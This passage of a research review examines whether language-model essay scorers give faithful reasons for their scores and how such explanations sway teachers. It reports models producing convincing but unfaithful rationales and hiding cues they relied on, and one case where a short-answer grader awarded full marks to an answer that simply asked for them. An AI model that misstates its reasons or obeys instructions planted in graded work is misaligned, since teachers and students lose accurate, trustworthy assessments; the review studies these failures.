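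*MADRAG* (2026) divides scoring among three roles played by language models. An advocate points out the essay's strengths, a skeptic points out its weaknesses, and a judge weighs their arguments and gives the score. Before scoring, the judge also receives example essays from across the score range. The arguments on both sides could help a teacher with a borderline essay, but they also give the teacher more to read, and the amount of reading was the main complaint of the teaching assistants who tried Keulemans and Meller's prototype.

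Jin and colleagues tested instructions that come closest to addressing what a student with a low score wants to know. The model considers a score, then explains why the essay should not get the score just below or just above it. For the patience essay, it would have to explain why Organization deserves a 2 and not a 3. These instructions raised the average QWK for overall scores from 0.430 to 0.462 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 0.446 to 0.473 with Qwen3.7-Max. Asking only why the score should not be lower raised it further, to 0.471 and 0.506. Both models had been marking too harshly, and this question directed them to the essays' strengths. But a student would learn more from an explanation of why the score was not higher.

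### Whether large models still score poorly

RaDME's design assumes that large models explain well but score poorly. Models that anyone can download still scored poorly in late 2026. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, gave 18 such models a rubric and 1,000 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 10, and asked for an overall score and a one-sentence rationale. The best, GLM-5.2, reached a QWK of 0.604. Human raters agree at 0.745 on these essays, and testing programs usually require at least 0.70. Larger models were not reliably better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max also remained far below the 0.803 that Jin and colleagues got from their much smaller trained model on the original ASAP essays.

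The strongest commercial models may have closed the gap. Rangel and Davalos had four of them score 50 of the essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, about the same as human raters. With so few essays, the true figure for Fable 5.1 could plausibly be between 0.59 and 0.85. These figures also cover only overall scores, not traits such as organization or style. The OPRAISE trial found much weaker agreement when slightly older models scored university essays. The general claim that large models can't score essays is therefore out of date, but there is no good evidence yet that they can be trusted with trait scores.

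This weakens the case for distillation but doesn't eliminate it. Saving money is no longer a strong reason to distill, because scoring a class set of 150 essays with the downloadable models cost between 2 cents and $1.08. Privacy is a better reason. Rangel and Davalos note that data rules often prevent schools from sending student writing to outside companies, and a model as small as RaDME's could run on a school's own computers.

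Schools can also correct a large model's scores, but this creates a new problem for the rationales. The downloadable models gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% for human raters, and gave much less credit for length than the raters did. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to work out a correction that combines the three best models' average score with the essay's length. It raised QWK to 0.758 on the remaining essays. Length alone reached 0.688, and the researchers advise against using it to score essays when the result has serious consequences for students.

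In one of their examples, all three models gave a 610-word essay a 3, and the correction raised the score to 4. The human score was 5. A student who received the corrected score with one of the original rationales would read reasons for a 3.

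## Whether the stated reasons are the ones behind the score

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reports what determined the score. It can be either without the other. The SHAP results in which Kumar and Boulanger's scorer gave credit for sentence fragments were probably close to faithful, but no teacher would accept them as reasons. A rationale that faults the patience essay for jumping abruptly from its opening to a memory is plausible, but the program that wrote it may have given the 2 for Organization because the essay is short. A teacher can't discover this by rereading the essay, because the jump is there whatever the score was based on.

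*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for the systematic production of convincing but unfaithful explanations. It points out that verifying faithfulness directly would mean controlling everything in a text that might influence a model. Researchers therefore test what should follow from an explanation. If a feature of an essay really lowered the score, changing that feature should change the score.

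### Deleting, rewriting and changing the rubric

The simplest test is to delete the evidence an explanation cites and score the essay again. If an explanation cites the patience essay's last sentence for rounding off the story, deleting that sentence should lower the Organization score. But the score may also change simply because the deletion leaves a gap, and the test can't be used when an explanation cites something the essay lacks, such as an account of the wait.

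Changing only one thing in the essay largely avoids both problems. A developer could correct "Being patience" to "Being patient", leave everything else alone and see whether the Conventions score rises from 4. If it doesn't, the error may have had no influence, or too little to change a whole-number score. The developer should then compare the unrounded predictions, or correct at once all the errors the rationale mentions.

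*Beyond Agreement* (2024) describes an early use of this test on essays. Smaller trained models agreed better with human raters, but general language models responded to changes in the essays more as the rubric would require. Their written feedback also reflected much of what had changed. This counts in favour of their explanations, although feedback can reflect changes in an essay without giving the reasons for its score.

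Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 20 argumentative essay prompts and rewrote each answer in three ways, keeping the content the same. Two language models then scored all the versions from 1 to 10. The instructions were to judge only the content, and included the line "Do NOT penalize for informal language or non-standard English." The table shows the average drop in score for each kind of rewriting.

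| Rewriting | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same rewriting made little difference to answers in mathematics and programming. Slang may have made some essays less persuasive as well as less formal. The study gives no human scores for the rewritten versions, so it doesn't show how much a human grader with the same instructions would have deducted. Still, an explanation of either model's scores based on content alone, as the instructions implied, would have left out a real cause.

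Researchers can test explanations that cite the rubric by changing the rubric. Scores should change if its requirements do, but not if only its wording does. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, gave four models a full rubric, a simplified one or none. Three were about as accurate with the simplified rubric as with the full one, and the fourth did worse with more detail. If a rubric's fine distinctions add so little, a rationale that quotes one may not reflect what decided the score. But individual scores can change even when average accuracy doesn't, so this result is only a reason for suspicion.

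But a rubric's wording sometimes affects scores when it shouldn't. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), reordering or paraphrasing a rubric tended to shift scores more under methods that gave the model the raw rubric text. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared how harshly a panel of language models scored essays under two wordings of the same rubric. The ranking of models from harshest to most lenient stayed nearly the same for Portuguese essays (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably for English essays (0.56).

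Rubrics affect scores much more for exam answers than for essays. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that without a rubric, models gave higher scores and agreed less with each other. But nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer, which an essay about patience doesn't have.

### Rationales written for known scores

RaDME learned to write rationales from examples generated by a large model, which was given the human scores but not the raters' reasons. Those examples were therefore guesses about why the raters gave their scores, and RaDME learned to produce similar ones.

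Do and colleagues had GPT-4 compare rationales that the large model wrote with and without the human scores. GPT-4 rated the ones written with the scores higher for coherence, accuracy, completeness and especially specificity. This is what one would expect if a model can write more definite reasons when it is given the score, and it shows only that the rationales became more plausible. The reasons can also change with the score, as they did for Organization in the patience essay.

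Tapwal and colleagues tested this kind of dependence in a controlled experiment, using summaries instead of essays. A language model chose the better of two summaries, one from a traditional program and one from another language model, and explained its choice. The researchers kept the summaries the same but hid, showed or swapped the labels identifying their sources, or replaced the labels with a meaningless badge. Both the choices and the explanations shifted substantially with the labels. Schools should probably worry about similar cues, such as a student's name or previous grade, reaching a model along with the essay.

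RaDME generates its score before the rationale, so the rationale can't have produced the score. The rationale may still be true, because the same qualities of the essay could have shaped both. A teacher may also decide on a mark before working out how to explain it.

Training on rationales improved RaDME's scoring, but shuffled rationales helped the small models in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments nearly as much as intact ones. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that RaDME scores essays for the reasons it gives. A direct test would be to correct the errors a rationale names and score the essay again. Do and colleagues instead had language models rate the rationales, which measures how plausible the rationales are.

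Writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Tapwal and colleagues cite work by Turpin and others in which models relied on hidden cues but left them out of the reasoning they wrote before answering. In Tapwal and colleagues' stricter remedy, the model writes notes on each criterion and cites passages to support them, the program locks the notes, and the model then scores from the notes alone. This markedly reduced the influence of the labels. A bias could still enter while the model is writing the notes, but a teacher would at least have everything the score was based on.

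### Deleting the sentences behind a score

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) ran the deletion test on a large scale, with transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons. An expert had rated each of about 6,000 fifteen-minute segments from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. The researchers trained eight small language models on most of the segments and kept 1,230 for testing. They also gave nine general language models one example of each score and asked them to rate the test segments.

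SHAP, which divides a score among the parts of the input, ranked the sentences by their influence on the trained models' scores. The general models received the transcript with numbered sentences and listed ten as the most influential, so the study tested their choice of evidence, not written rationales. Bueno and colleagues then deleted the ten sentences one at a time, and the model that had produced the score rated what was left.

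They conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful, but the totals alone hardly support this. After all ten deletions, scores had fallen by an average of 0.18 points across the trained models and 0.17 across the general ones. The methods differed more at the first deletion. Removing SHAP's top sentence lowered the score in all seven trained models with step-by-step figures, by about 0.04 points on average. Removing the sentence a general model had itself ranked highest made almost no difference on average, and in five of the nine models the score rose slightly.

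Both methods did better than chance in the six models that the researchers checked against random deletions, though sometimes only slightly. Scores from BERT large, a trained model, fell by an average of 0.33 points after the ten sentences SHAP chose were deleted, and by 0.08 after ten random deletions. For Mistral Small, a general model, the figures were 0.03 and 0.02. These averages may understate how much the sentences chosen by both methods affected the scores, because sentences that raised a score and sentences that lowered it cancel out.

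The stronger argument for SHAP comes from swapping the lists. Deleting the general models' choices from the trained models' input changed scores much less than deleting SHAP's choices did. In the other direction, deleting SHAP's top sentence often caused a large immediate shift in a general model's score. This second result counts against the general models' explanations, because SHAP, which had not been run on those models, sometimes found more influential text than they did. The first result is weaker evidence, because a faithful explanation of one model's score need not fit another model, and the two sets of lists shared only one or two sentences in ten.

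The instructions also put the general models at a disadvantage. They presented the score as an expert's rating, although a model had produced it. Each general model was therefore explaining a supposedly human score, much like the large model behind RaDME. A fairer test would have asked each model to explain its own score.

The models also scored the segments poorly, which left little to explain. The best of the trained models missed the expert's rating by 0.96 points on average, exactly the same error as giving every segment the same middle score. The general models all did worse.

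Anyone could apply the method to essays, and Bueno and colleagues suggest doing so, but their results apply only loosely to them. A segment can have more than 200 sentences, so removing one changes little, whereas removing one from the patience essay would cut a fifth of its sentences. The ratings also concern how teachers respond to students, which is unlike anything in an essay rubric. The study does show that a language model's list of influential sentences can be a poor guide to what affects its score, so developers should test such lists before showing them to teachers.

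### Pushing on one criterion inside the model

Deletion tests don't examine what happens inside the scorer. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, intervened in models' internal calculations to test whether separate rubric criteria control the score. They studied 25 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, with publicly available weights and up to about 10 billion parameters. The models scored 75 responses from an English test for college students in Taiwan, ranging from short answers of about 47 words to essays of about 214.

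Each layer of a model represents the text as a long list of numbers. Huang and colleagues first tried to predict the human scores from these numbers, a technique called probing. For the essays, the best layer explained an average of 77% of the variation in human scores, compared with 43% for the short answers. The models therefore contained information about quality, but they may not have used it to produce their scores.

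To find out how the models represented each criterion, the researchers had another language model damage each of 26 strong responses on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters correctly identified the damaged criterion in all 104 versions. The average difference between the numbers for the intact and damaged versions gave a direction for each criterion. These directions were partly separate in the two longer tasks but not in the short answers.

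The researchers then tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's numbers while it scored a damaged response. If the criteria worked as separate controls, the grammar direction should raise the score of a response with damaged grammar more than the vocabulary direction does. Five of the six directions raised the score when they matched the damage, by averages of 0.17 to 0.36 points. But the matching direction raised the score only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, or about 2% of its effect. This advantage reached 8% for the most reliably measured directions. It stayed at about 2% among the seven models that agreed best with human raters, so closer agreement didn't bring separate control of the criteria.

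The direction for spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect, and the one for the relevance of arguments had no detectable effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that the scores may depend more on surface features than on the information about quality that probing found inside the models.

If this holds for deployed scorers, a separate rationale for each trait could mislead readers into thinking the model judged each trait separately. A model might write about grammar under Conventions and structure under Organization while basing both scores on one general impression. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it measured only an overall score. A scorer that judged grammar and vocabulary separately and added the results might also respond to both directions, though less to vocabulary if that was already near the top of the scale. The models were also small, and their scores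 agreed only modestly with human ones (a median correlation of 0.41). Models trained to follow instructions may behave differently.

### Whether human graders do better

Human raters also let an overall impression influence their trait scores, which researchers call the halo effect. Huang and colleagues had no human scores for the separate criteria, so they couldn't tell whether the models had merged judgments that people keep apart or had reproduced the human halo effect.

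Sunkavalli compared the halo effect in language models and trained raters on ASAP prompts 7 (the patience prompt) and 8. The study measured the effect as the correlation that remains between a rater's trait scores after a statistical model accounts for essay quality.

| Prompt | Language models, median | Language models, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
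| 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The models do somewhat better than people on these figures. An earlier comparison, which Sunkavalli had planned before collecting any data, gave the opposite result, but it was between scores for Portuguese essays and scores for English ones. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved. Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect in the Portuguese essays, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16, so schools can reduce it whether or not the models do better than people.

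A halo effect in the scores doesn't establish whether graders' explanations are faithful. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) argue in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* that they often are not. They cite psychological research from 1977 showing that people often can't report accurately what drove their decisions. Their own evidence comes from 400 grading records in which 10 tutors marked 100 stories by secondary school students. The tutors scored each story out of 40 across ten criteria and highlighted passages as evidence for particular criteria.

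The researchers reconstructed a score from each record to measure how much of the judgment the explanation supported. Removing a criterion such as Description lowered the reconstructed score substantially, but they report that removing highlighted passages had little effect. They infer that tutors may choose the passages after deciding on a mark, to justify it.

The formula can't support that inference. For a criterion with *n* highlighted passages, a mark of *m* and a maximum of *M*, the support is

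p = (1/n) × (m/M + m/M + … + m/M) = m/M

with one identical term for each passage. In one record, a tutor highlighted four passages for Characters and gave a third of the available marks. The average of four thirds is a third, and so is the average of three, two or one. Removing some of the passages therefore can't change the result, whatever was in the tutor's mind. If all four go, the formula sets the support to zero, exactly as if the criterion itself had gone. The contrast between criteria and passages follows from the arithmetic.

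The percentages in the paper come only from removing criteria. Removing Description, Theme Depth and Characters lowered the reconstructed score by about 25% on average, while removing Opening, Ending and Plot lowered it by less than 1%. But the researchers had used the same measure to sort the criteria into these two groups, so the difference confirms very little.

Other findings don't depend on the formula. Differences in tutors' severity accounted for about 7% of the variation in total marks, though the numbers in that analysis correspond to 50 essays and 183 records, not the full set. The number of passages a tutor highlighted for each criterion explained only 16% of the variation in total marks. This is also weak evidence that the tutors were dishonest or lacked self-knowledge, since one very bad passage can justify a low mark. Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that their tests keep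 the marks fixed and can't show what caused them. To find the cause, someone would have to rewrite the highlighted passages and have comparable tutors mark both versions.

### When an unfaithful reason is still useful

If people can't reliably report their own reasons, it may seem unfair to demand faithful explanations from a machine. A mathematician can guess a result and prove it later, and readers judge only the proof. Similarly, the rationale for the patience essay's Conventions score names two real errors. A teacher who finds them, consults the rubric and agrees with the 4 has good grounds for that score, however the program arrived at it. The errors are then the teacher's own reasons, so the rationale is faithful to the teacher's decision.

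This reply works well for particular errors but less well for scores. Unlike a valid proof, which establishes its result, true remarks about an essay seldom establish whether it deserves a 2 or a 3. A rationale for the patience essay's 2 can accurately cite its abrupt jump, and a rationale for a 3 can accurately cite its return to the opening idea. To decide between the two scores, the teacher has to weigh everything the rationale left out, which means marking the essay. For Style or Voice there may be little to check, because a remark that simple sentences weaken the tone is itself a judgment.

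The reply fails when the true reason is one the teacher would reject. Suppose a scorer takes two marks off an essay for informal English, giving it a 6 instead of an 8, but the rationale mentions only a weak point in the argument. The teacher agrees that the point is weak and confirms the score without noticing the penalty for informal language. Checking has made an unfair score look better supported, and every student who writes that way will face the same penalty. Only a faithful explanation, or a test like the one by Jadhav and colleagues, would reveal the penalty. Before adopting a scorer, a school could run a small version of that test by rewriting twenty essays in a different style and comparing the scores.

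## How explanations change what graders do

A teacher who sees a program's reasons along with its score may like the program more, give a more accurate mark, write a better comment or finish sooner. An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another, so teachers' praise for a program is weak evidence of how accurately they mark with it. Teachers can mark wrongly by following the program's suggestion when it is wrong (over-reliance) or by rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance).

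In *When AI explains in natural language*, Li, Shan, Raković and colleagues (2025) had educators grade work and write feedback with no AI, with the important words highlighted, or with an explanation in ordinary sentences. According to Claire Labs' *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators’ grading and feedback practices*, a short summary of the experiment, the written explanations led to significantly better feedback than either alternative. Educators were also much more satisfied with them and more willing to use them. The written explanations showed more potential than the highlights to make grades more accurate, but the gains were not statistically significant. The summary doesn't give the number of educators or the size of any effect, so we can't tell whether the explanations failed to make grades more accurate or the experiment was too small to detect an improvement.

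It makes sense that comments would improve more easily than marks. A teacher can copy a remark such as "the story jumps from the opening to a memory" almost unchanged into a comment on the patience essay. To use it for marking, the teacher also has to decide how much the jump matters, and the remark doesn't help with that.

Claire Labs also reports that educators who had worked with AI support assessed more effectively in later tasks without it. If the improvement lasted, explanations would be useful for training new markers, but nobody has yet confirmed a long-term effect.

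### Real essays with a score, reasons and a confidence level

In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested AI support for essay grading. Ten college students in Beijing who were training to be teachers and five experienced English teachers each scored 50 English essays by Chinese high-school students. They then saw a language-model system's score, written explanation and confidence level for each essay, and could revise their own scores.

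With the system's help, the trainees' average agreement (QWK) with the official scores rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The experienced teachers' average rose from 0.71 to 0.77, but with only five of them the gain was not statistically significant. The system alone reached 0.73, so the trainees would have matched the official scores better by accepting every suggestion. The experienced teachers did slightly better with help than they or the system did alone.

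These gains may have little to do with the explanations. Every grader saw the score, the reasons and the confidence level together, so a grader who ignored the reasons could still have improved by moving toward the system's score. The system was also trained on other essays from the same collection, which gave it an advantage in predicting the official markers' scores. No group reviewed the essays a second time without AI, and a second look alone might have improved their grading a little.

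On a scale from 1 to 5, the experienced teachers rated the helpfulness of the scores at 4.6, the explanations at 4.7 and the confidence levels at 4.8. They also reported that the support made marking quicker, but the experiment couldn't confirm this because they had marked every essay before seeing the system's output.

### What written reasons do to right and wrong suggestions

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the suggestion, though in a much simpler task than essay grading. Participants read a tutor's comment to a student who had just solved a mathematics problem and judged whether it was effective praise. Effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort, unlike "good job". Of the 95 participants, 47 were trained tutors and 48 came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

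Each person judged 20 responses with each of five displays. One had no AI, and the other four showed a verdict from the language model GPT-4, either alone or with written reasoning, highlighted passages or both. The researchers chose the responses so that GPT-4's verdict was right on 16 responses in each set of 20. The table shows the tutors' averages.

| Display | Correct overall | Tutor wrong when AI wrong | Tutor wrong when AI right | Seconds per response |
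|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 52% | 25% | 6.7 |
| Verdict only | 70% | 66% | 21% | 5.9 |
| Verdict and reasoning | 73% | 75% | 16% | 10.3 |
| Verdict and highlights | 71% | 65% | 20% | 11.1 |
| Verdict and both | 73% | 72% | 16% | 11.9 |

Chen and colleagues measure over-reliance by how often people were wrong when the AI was wrong. This overstates the harm, because the tutors got 52% of those responses wrong without seeing a verdict. A wrong verdict raised their error rate by about 14 percentage points, and written reasoning added another 9. The Prolific participants followed wrong verdicts more often than the tutors did, and were wrong on 76% of these responses with the verdict only, 80% with reasoning, and 84% with reasoning and highlights.

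Across both groups, written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, while highlights had no clear effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy. For the tutors, both effects of reasoning were small. Over 20 responses, it led the average tutor to make about 0.4 more errors on the four wrong verdicts and about 0.8 fewer on the 16 right ones.

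Whether reasoning helps tutors overall depends on how often the AI is right. If reasoning always made tutors 9 points worse when the AI's verdict was wrong and 5 points better when it was right, it would reduce their accuracy whenever the AI was right less than about 64% of the time. In the OPRAISE trial, the models' combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for at most 63% of essays. The comparison is loose because an essay mark can be slightly off, unlike a yes-or-no verdict, but it suggests that persuasive reasons could do more harm in essay grading than they did with these tutors.

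Tutors also took nearly twice as long when they saw the AI's reasoning as when they saw only its verdict, and longer than when they had no AI at all. Chen and colleagues suspect that the experiment encouraged people to be careful, and ask whether a busy teacher marking late at night would skip the explanation and follow the verdict. An explanation would add proportionally less time to grading a long essay, though a program that explains five traits would give the teacher five explanations to read.

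The tutors were 22 years old on average, and without AI they did no better at this task than the Prolific participants, who got 71% right. The paper nevertheless presents them as experts who do worse because they override good advice. The results show that people gain by following a machine that is more accurate than they are, but provide little evidence about teachers who mark essays better than the program does.

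### Harsh marks that teachers let stand

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a large experiment in Greece that doesn't fit well with the common claim that teachers distrust machine scores. In the experiment, 1,339 teachers saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers were told that the mark came from a colleague, and the other half that it came from an AI grading system. The suggested mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the exercise deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and it deserved a 2. Each teacher saw one combination of source and version and gave the mark they thought was right.

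| Suggested mark of 5 | Right mark | Average error, human label | Average error, AI label | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have an error of 3. With harsh marks, the average error was 0.20 points larger under the AI label, or about 14%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers such as subject, region and experience, the gap grew to 0.30 points, or 22%, which they report as their main result. The plausible range for the adjusted gap is 0.10 to 0.50. With lenient marks, the label made no significant difference.

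The label accounts for only a small part of the error. Teachers who believed that a colleague had given the harsh mark still missed the right one by 1.38 points on average, although they could have worked it out from the list. Some of that error probably comes from the influence of the suggested 5. But no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of it may also reflect teachers' own views of what four right answers out of five deserve.

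To find out why the label mattered, the researchers asked teachers to rate whoever had given the mark on ability, responsibility, fairness and two other qualities. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through each rating. Perceived ability accounted for 73% of the effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. These add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each rating separately and the ratings overlap.

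These ratings are weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because teachers gave them after choosing a mark, and some may have rated the grader highly because they had just agreed with it. The paper also reports the ratings inconsistently. According to one passage, teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both versions, but according to another, the AI label raised perceived ability in the harsh version. Goulas and colleagues call the results suggestive, and the idea that teachers defer to AI because they consider it competent remains unproven.

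On average, the teachers leaned against letting AI grade (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5) and against seeing this as ethical (−1.3). A school can't assume that teachers with such doubts will catch a machine's mistakes. The effect on harsh marks appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though some of the differences between groups are uncertain.

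The task differed from essay grading in an important way, since an essay never comes with a list of what is right and wrong in it. Goulas and colleagues say that uncertainty and time pressure could make teachers rely more on the machine or make them more inclined to use their own judgment. The experiment didn't vary explanations, so it can't show whether giving a reason for the harsh 5 would have helped teachers notice the mistake or made it more convincing.

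Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, that would have about 1,500 teachers grade with no AI, with an AI grade, or with an AI grade plus a one-sentence rationale and some information about the task and rubric. Some of the AI grades would be wrong. The trial would show whether the rationale and information together help teachers tell correct AI grades from wrong ones, but not how much each contributes. A second registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), would compare 3,000 teachers working without AI, with an ordinary chatbot, or with an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. Neither registry entry reports results.

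### Drafts, edits and time

There is better evidence that AI text helps graders write comments than that it helps them assign marks. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a semester-long experiment in a university machine-learning course with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. Comments were optional, and assistants had seldom written them. For some answers, chosen at random, a browser extension showed the assistant an AI-written draft comment after they had graded the answer. The assistant could send, edit or ignore the draft.

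The drafts raised the share of answers with a comment by 10.8 percentage points and made comments about 40 characters longer. Expert judges generally preferred the comments written with AI help because they were more specific. Students rated both kinds about equally useful, but they rated only some of the comments.

The assistants spent about as long on each comment as before and wrote more of them, so their average time on feedback rose by about 11 seconds per answer. In interviews, they said the drafts helped them start writing, put into words what they already had in mind, and check their reading of an answer. As the semester went on, they wrote fewer comments and used fewer drafts, but they still commented more often when they had a draft.

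Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) also reports that instructors who had AI suggestions gave better feedback, in this case on student essays. The experienced teaching assistants in that project said such feedback takes work because they have to connect each comment to the rubric, find evidence for it in the essay and write something the student can act on without giving away the answer.

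Teachers often send AI comments without editing them. In one set of records, 117 teachers reviewed 1,349 pieces of AI-written feedback and left about 80% of them unchanged. About half of the teachers never edited anything, while about a tenth edited more than two-thirds of their pieces. Their habits probably differ a great deal, because they reviewed between 11 and 12 pieces each on average, and if every teacher had reviewed that many and had a one-in-five chance of editing each piece, fewer than a tenth would have made no edits.

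When a teacher leaves a comment unchanged, the records don't show whether the teacher read it carefully and thought it was good, or barely read it. The comments that teachers edited tended to be longer, and teachers usually shortened them, often cutting detailed explanations down to brief corrections. This may suit students who wouldn't read a long comment, but it may also remove what they most need, since Wisniewski and colleagues found larger effects for feedback that contained more information.

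### Why a fluent reason can lower scrutiny

Accurate remarks can make a wrong score seem well judged. Suppose a program gives the patience essay a 2 for Conventions, where the human raters gave a 4, and cites the errors "Being patience" and "Me and my group". A teacher who checks will find both errors and may trust the score, even though the reasons leave out everything the student got right.

Language models also write as fluently about a wrong score as about a right one, as Do and colleagues' rationales for the patience essay showed. A colleague who was unsure about a mark would probably sound unsure, so teachers used to that cue may take a confident paragraph as a sign that the score is accurate.

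Mistakes in an explanation don't reliably make people wary either. Chen and colleagues describe earlier experiments with images in which an AI gave the right answer and a faulty explanation. Most participants tried to make sense of the explanation rather than immediately doubting the answer. Misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than misleading text, and a wrong picture combined with wrong text could doubly mislead people. So although highlights had no clear effect in the tutoring experiment, they aren't necessarily safe elsewhere.

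Chen and colleagues recorded what people decided and how long they took, but not what they read or thought about. The tutors probably spent the extra four seconds on the explanation rather than on the response itself.

### Confidence cues

A program can also show a confidence figure with each score, so that teachers can concentrate on those with low figures. This works only if scores with higher confidence figures are more often right, which depends a great deal on how the program calculates the figures.

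The easiest way for a teacher to judge whether a mark is reliable is to ask the model how confident it is, but this seems to be useless. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), researchers had Claude, Gemini and GPT models mark 153 assignments under 27 sets of instructions and rate their confidence in each mark from 0 to 100. Claude's ratings averaged 60, GPT's 77 and Gemini's 88. Each model's ratings hardly varied, and its most common rating appeared in 39–56% of cases. Claude's confidence had no relation to the size of its errors, and for Gemini and GPT, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors.

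A developer could instead have the model mark each essay several times and treat agreement between the marks as confidence. This costs more, and agreement would not distinguish right marks from wrong ones if the model repeated both equally reliably, as Gemini did in the OPRAISE trial.

A more promising method is to calculate confidence from the probabilities a system assigns to each possible score when it grades an essay, as Xiao and colleagues' system does. Its agreement with human scores was clearly higher on essays where it was more confident. On low-confidence essays, its QWK was 0.55, compared with 0.57 for trainees and 0.68 for experienced teachers. Sending those essays to an experienced teacher would therefore help, but sending them to a trainee would help very little.

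*CHiLLER* (2026) describes a grader for short answers that either accepts its own grade or sends the answer to the teacher, depending on its confidence. The teacher can see which words influenced the grade and correct it before the student receives it. How well the grader's confidence matched its accuracy depended strongly on the course, so a school would need to test it on its own students' work. In one test, an insufficiently adapted version gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that simply asked for them. A student who discovered this trick would get full marks without the teacher reviewing the answer.

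Confidence levels affect how much teachers check and where they look. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) describes a tool for handwritten science and mathematics work that labels each grade as high, medium or low confidence. The paper suggests that instructors might rely entirely on the AI for homework and, for exams, review by hand only the grades below high confidence. This saves time, but any error with a high-confidence label will stand unless somebody complains. *Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) cites earlier work in which 22% of wrong scores carried high confidence.

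### Designs that might raise scrutiny

The most direct way to keep a suggested score from influencing teachers is to have them mark the essay first, so that they have their own judgment to compare it with. Xiao and colleagues' graders worked this way, and one of the teaching assistants who tried the KU Leuven prototype asked to do the same. This saves no marking time, but a department could ask for it only on a sample of essays or on borderline ones. Tools such as *Pensieve Grader* already let instructors hide the AI's grade.

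Graders can be shown AI-drafted comments after they have chosen a grade. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, the assistant saw the draft only after grading the answer, so the draft had little chance to influence the grade. This order keeps most of the benefits of AI text for graders and avoids much of the risk that it will influence their marks.

An explanation can also cover each step of the grading separately. Uma and colleagues built a grader for primary-school mathematics in which several language-model roles find the relevant marking guidelines, write a rubric, mark the answer twice independently and settle any disagreement, with a short explanation at each step. A workshop with five teachers had shown them why the steps matter. Two teachers took one mark off the same answer, one because the units were missing and the other because the form of the answer was wrong as well. Their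 disagreement showed only when they saw another student's answer, which had the right units in the wrong form. The first teacher gave it full marks, and a senior teacher ruled that this was a mistake.

Fourteen teachers then tried the grader. The format of the explanation and the confidence level both influenced whether they were willing to let it do the marking. Explanations in stages had a positive likelihood ratio of 11.5, compared with 4.6 for summaries. This ratio divides how often people make a judgment when it is correct by how often they make it when it is not, so a higher figure means they tell the two cases apart better. The exact figures are uncertain because only 14 teachers took part. Mathematics answers also consist of steps that are right or wrong, which makes staged explanations easier to check than they would be for an essay's style or organization.

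The researchers propose matching the amount of explanation to the program's confidence. This would save teachers some reading, but it would depend heavily on that confidence being accurate.

An essay-scoring program could show the case against its own score. Jin and colleagues' instructions already have a model generate reasons why an essay should not get the next score up or down. A teacher who saw the best argument for a 3 beside the argument for a 2 would find it harder to confirm the 2 just because its reasons were true. Chen and colleagues mention a similar effect in the earlier image experiments, where people were more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. No one has tested whether teachers would catch more wrong essay scores this way, and they would have twice as much to read.

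A school can check how closely its teachers review the scores by adding a few it knows are wrong to an ordinary batch and counting how many the teachers correct before the marks go out. Goulas and colleagues added wrong scores in a similar way in their survey.

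## How explanations change what students think and do

Students decide whether to believe their scores, contest them or act on them. Most experiments measure whether students believe their scores, usually by asking how much they trust the grader. Few measure what students then do with their essays.

### A lower grade than expected

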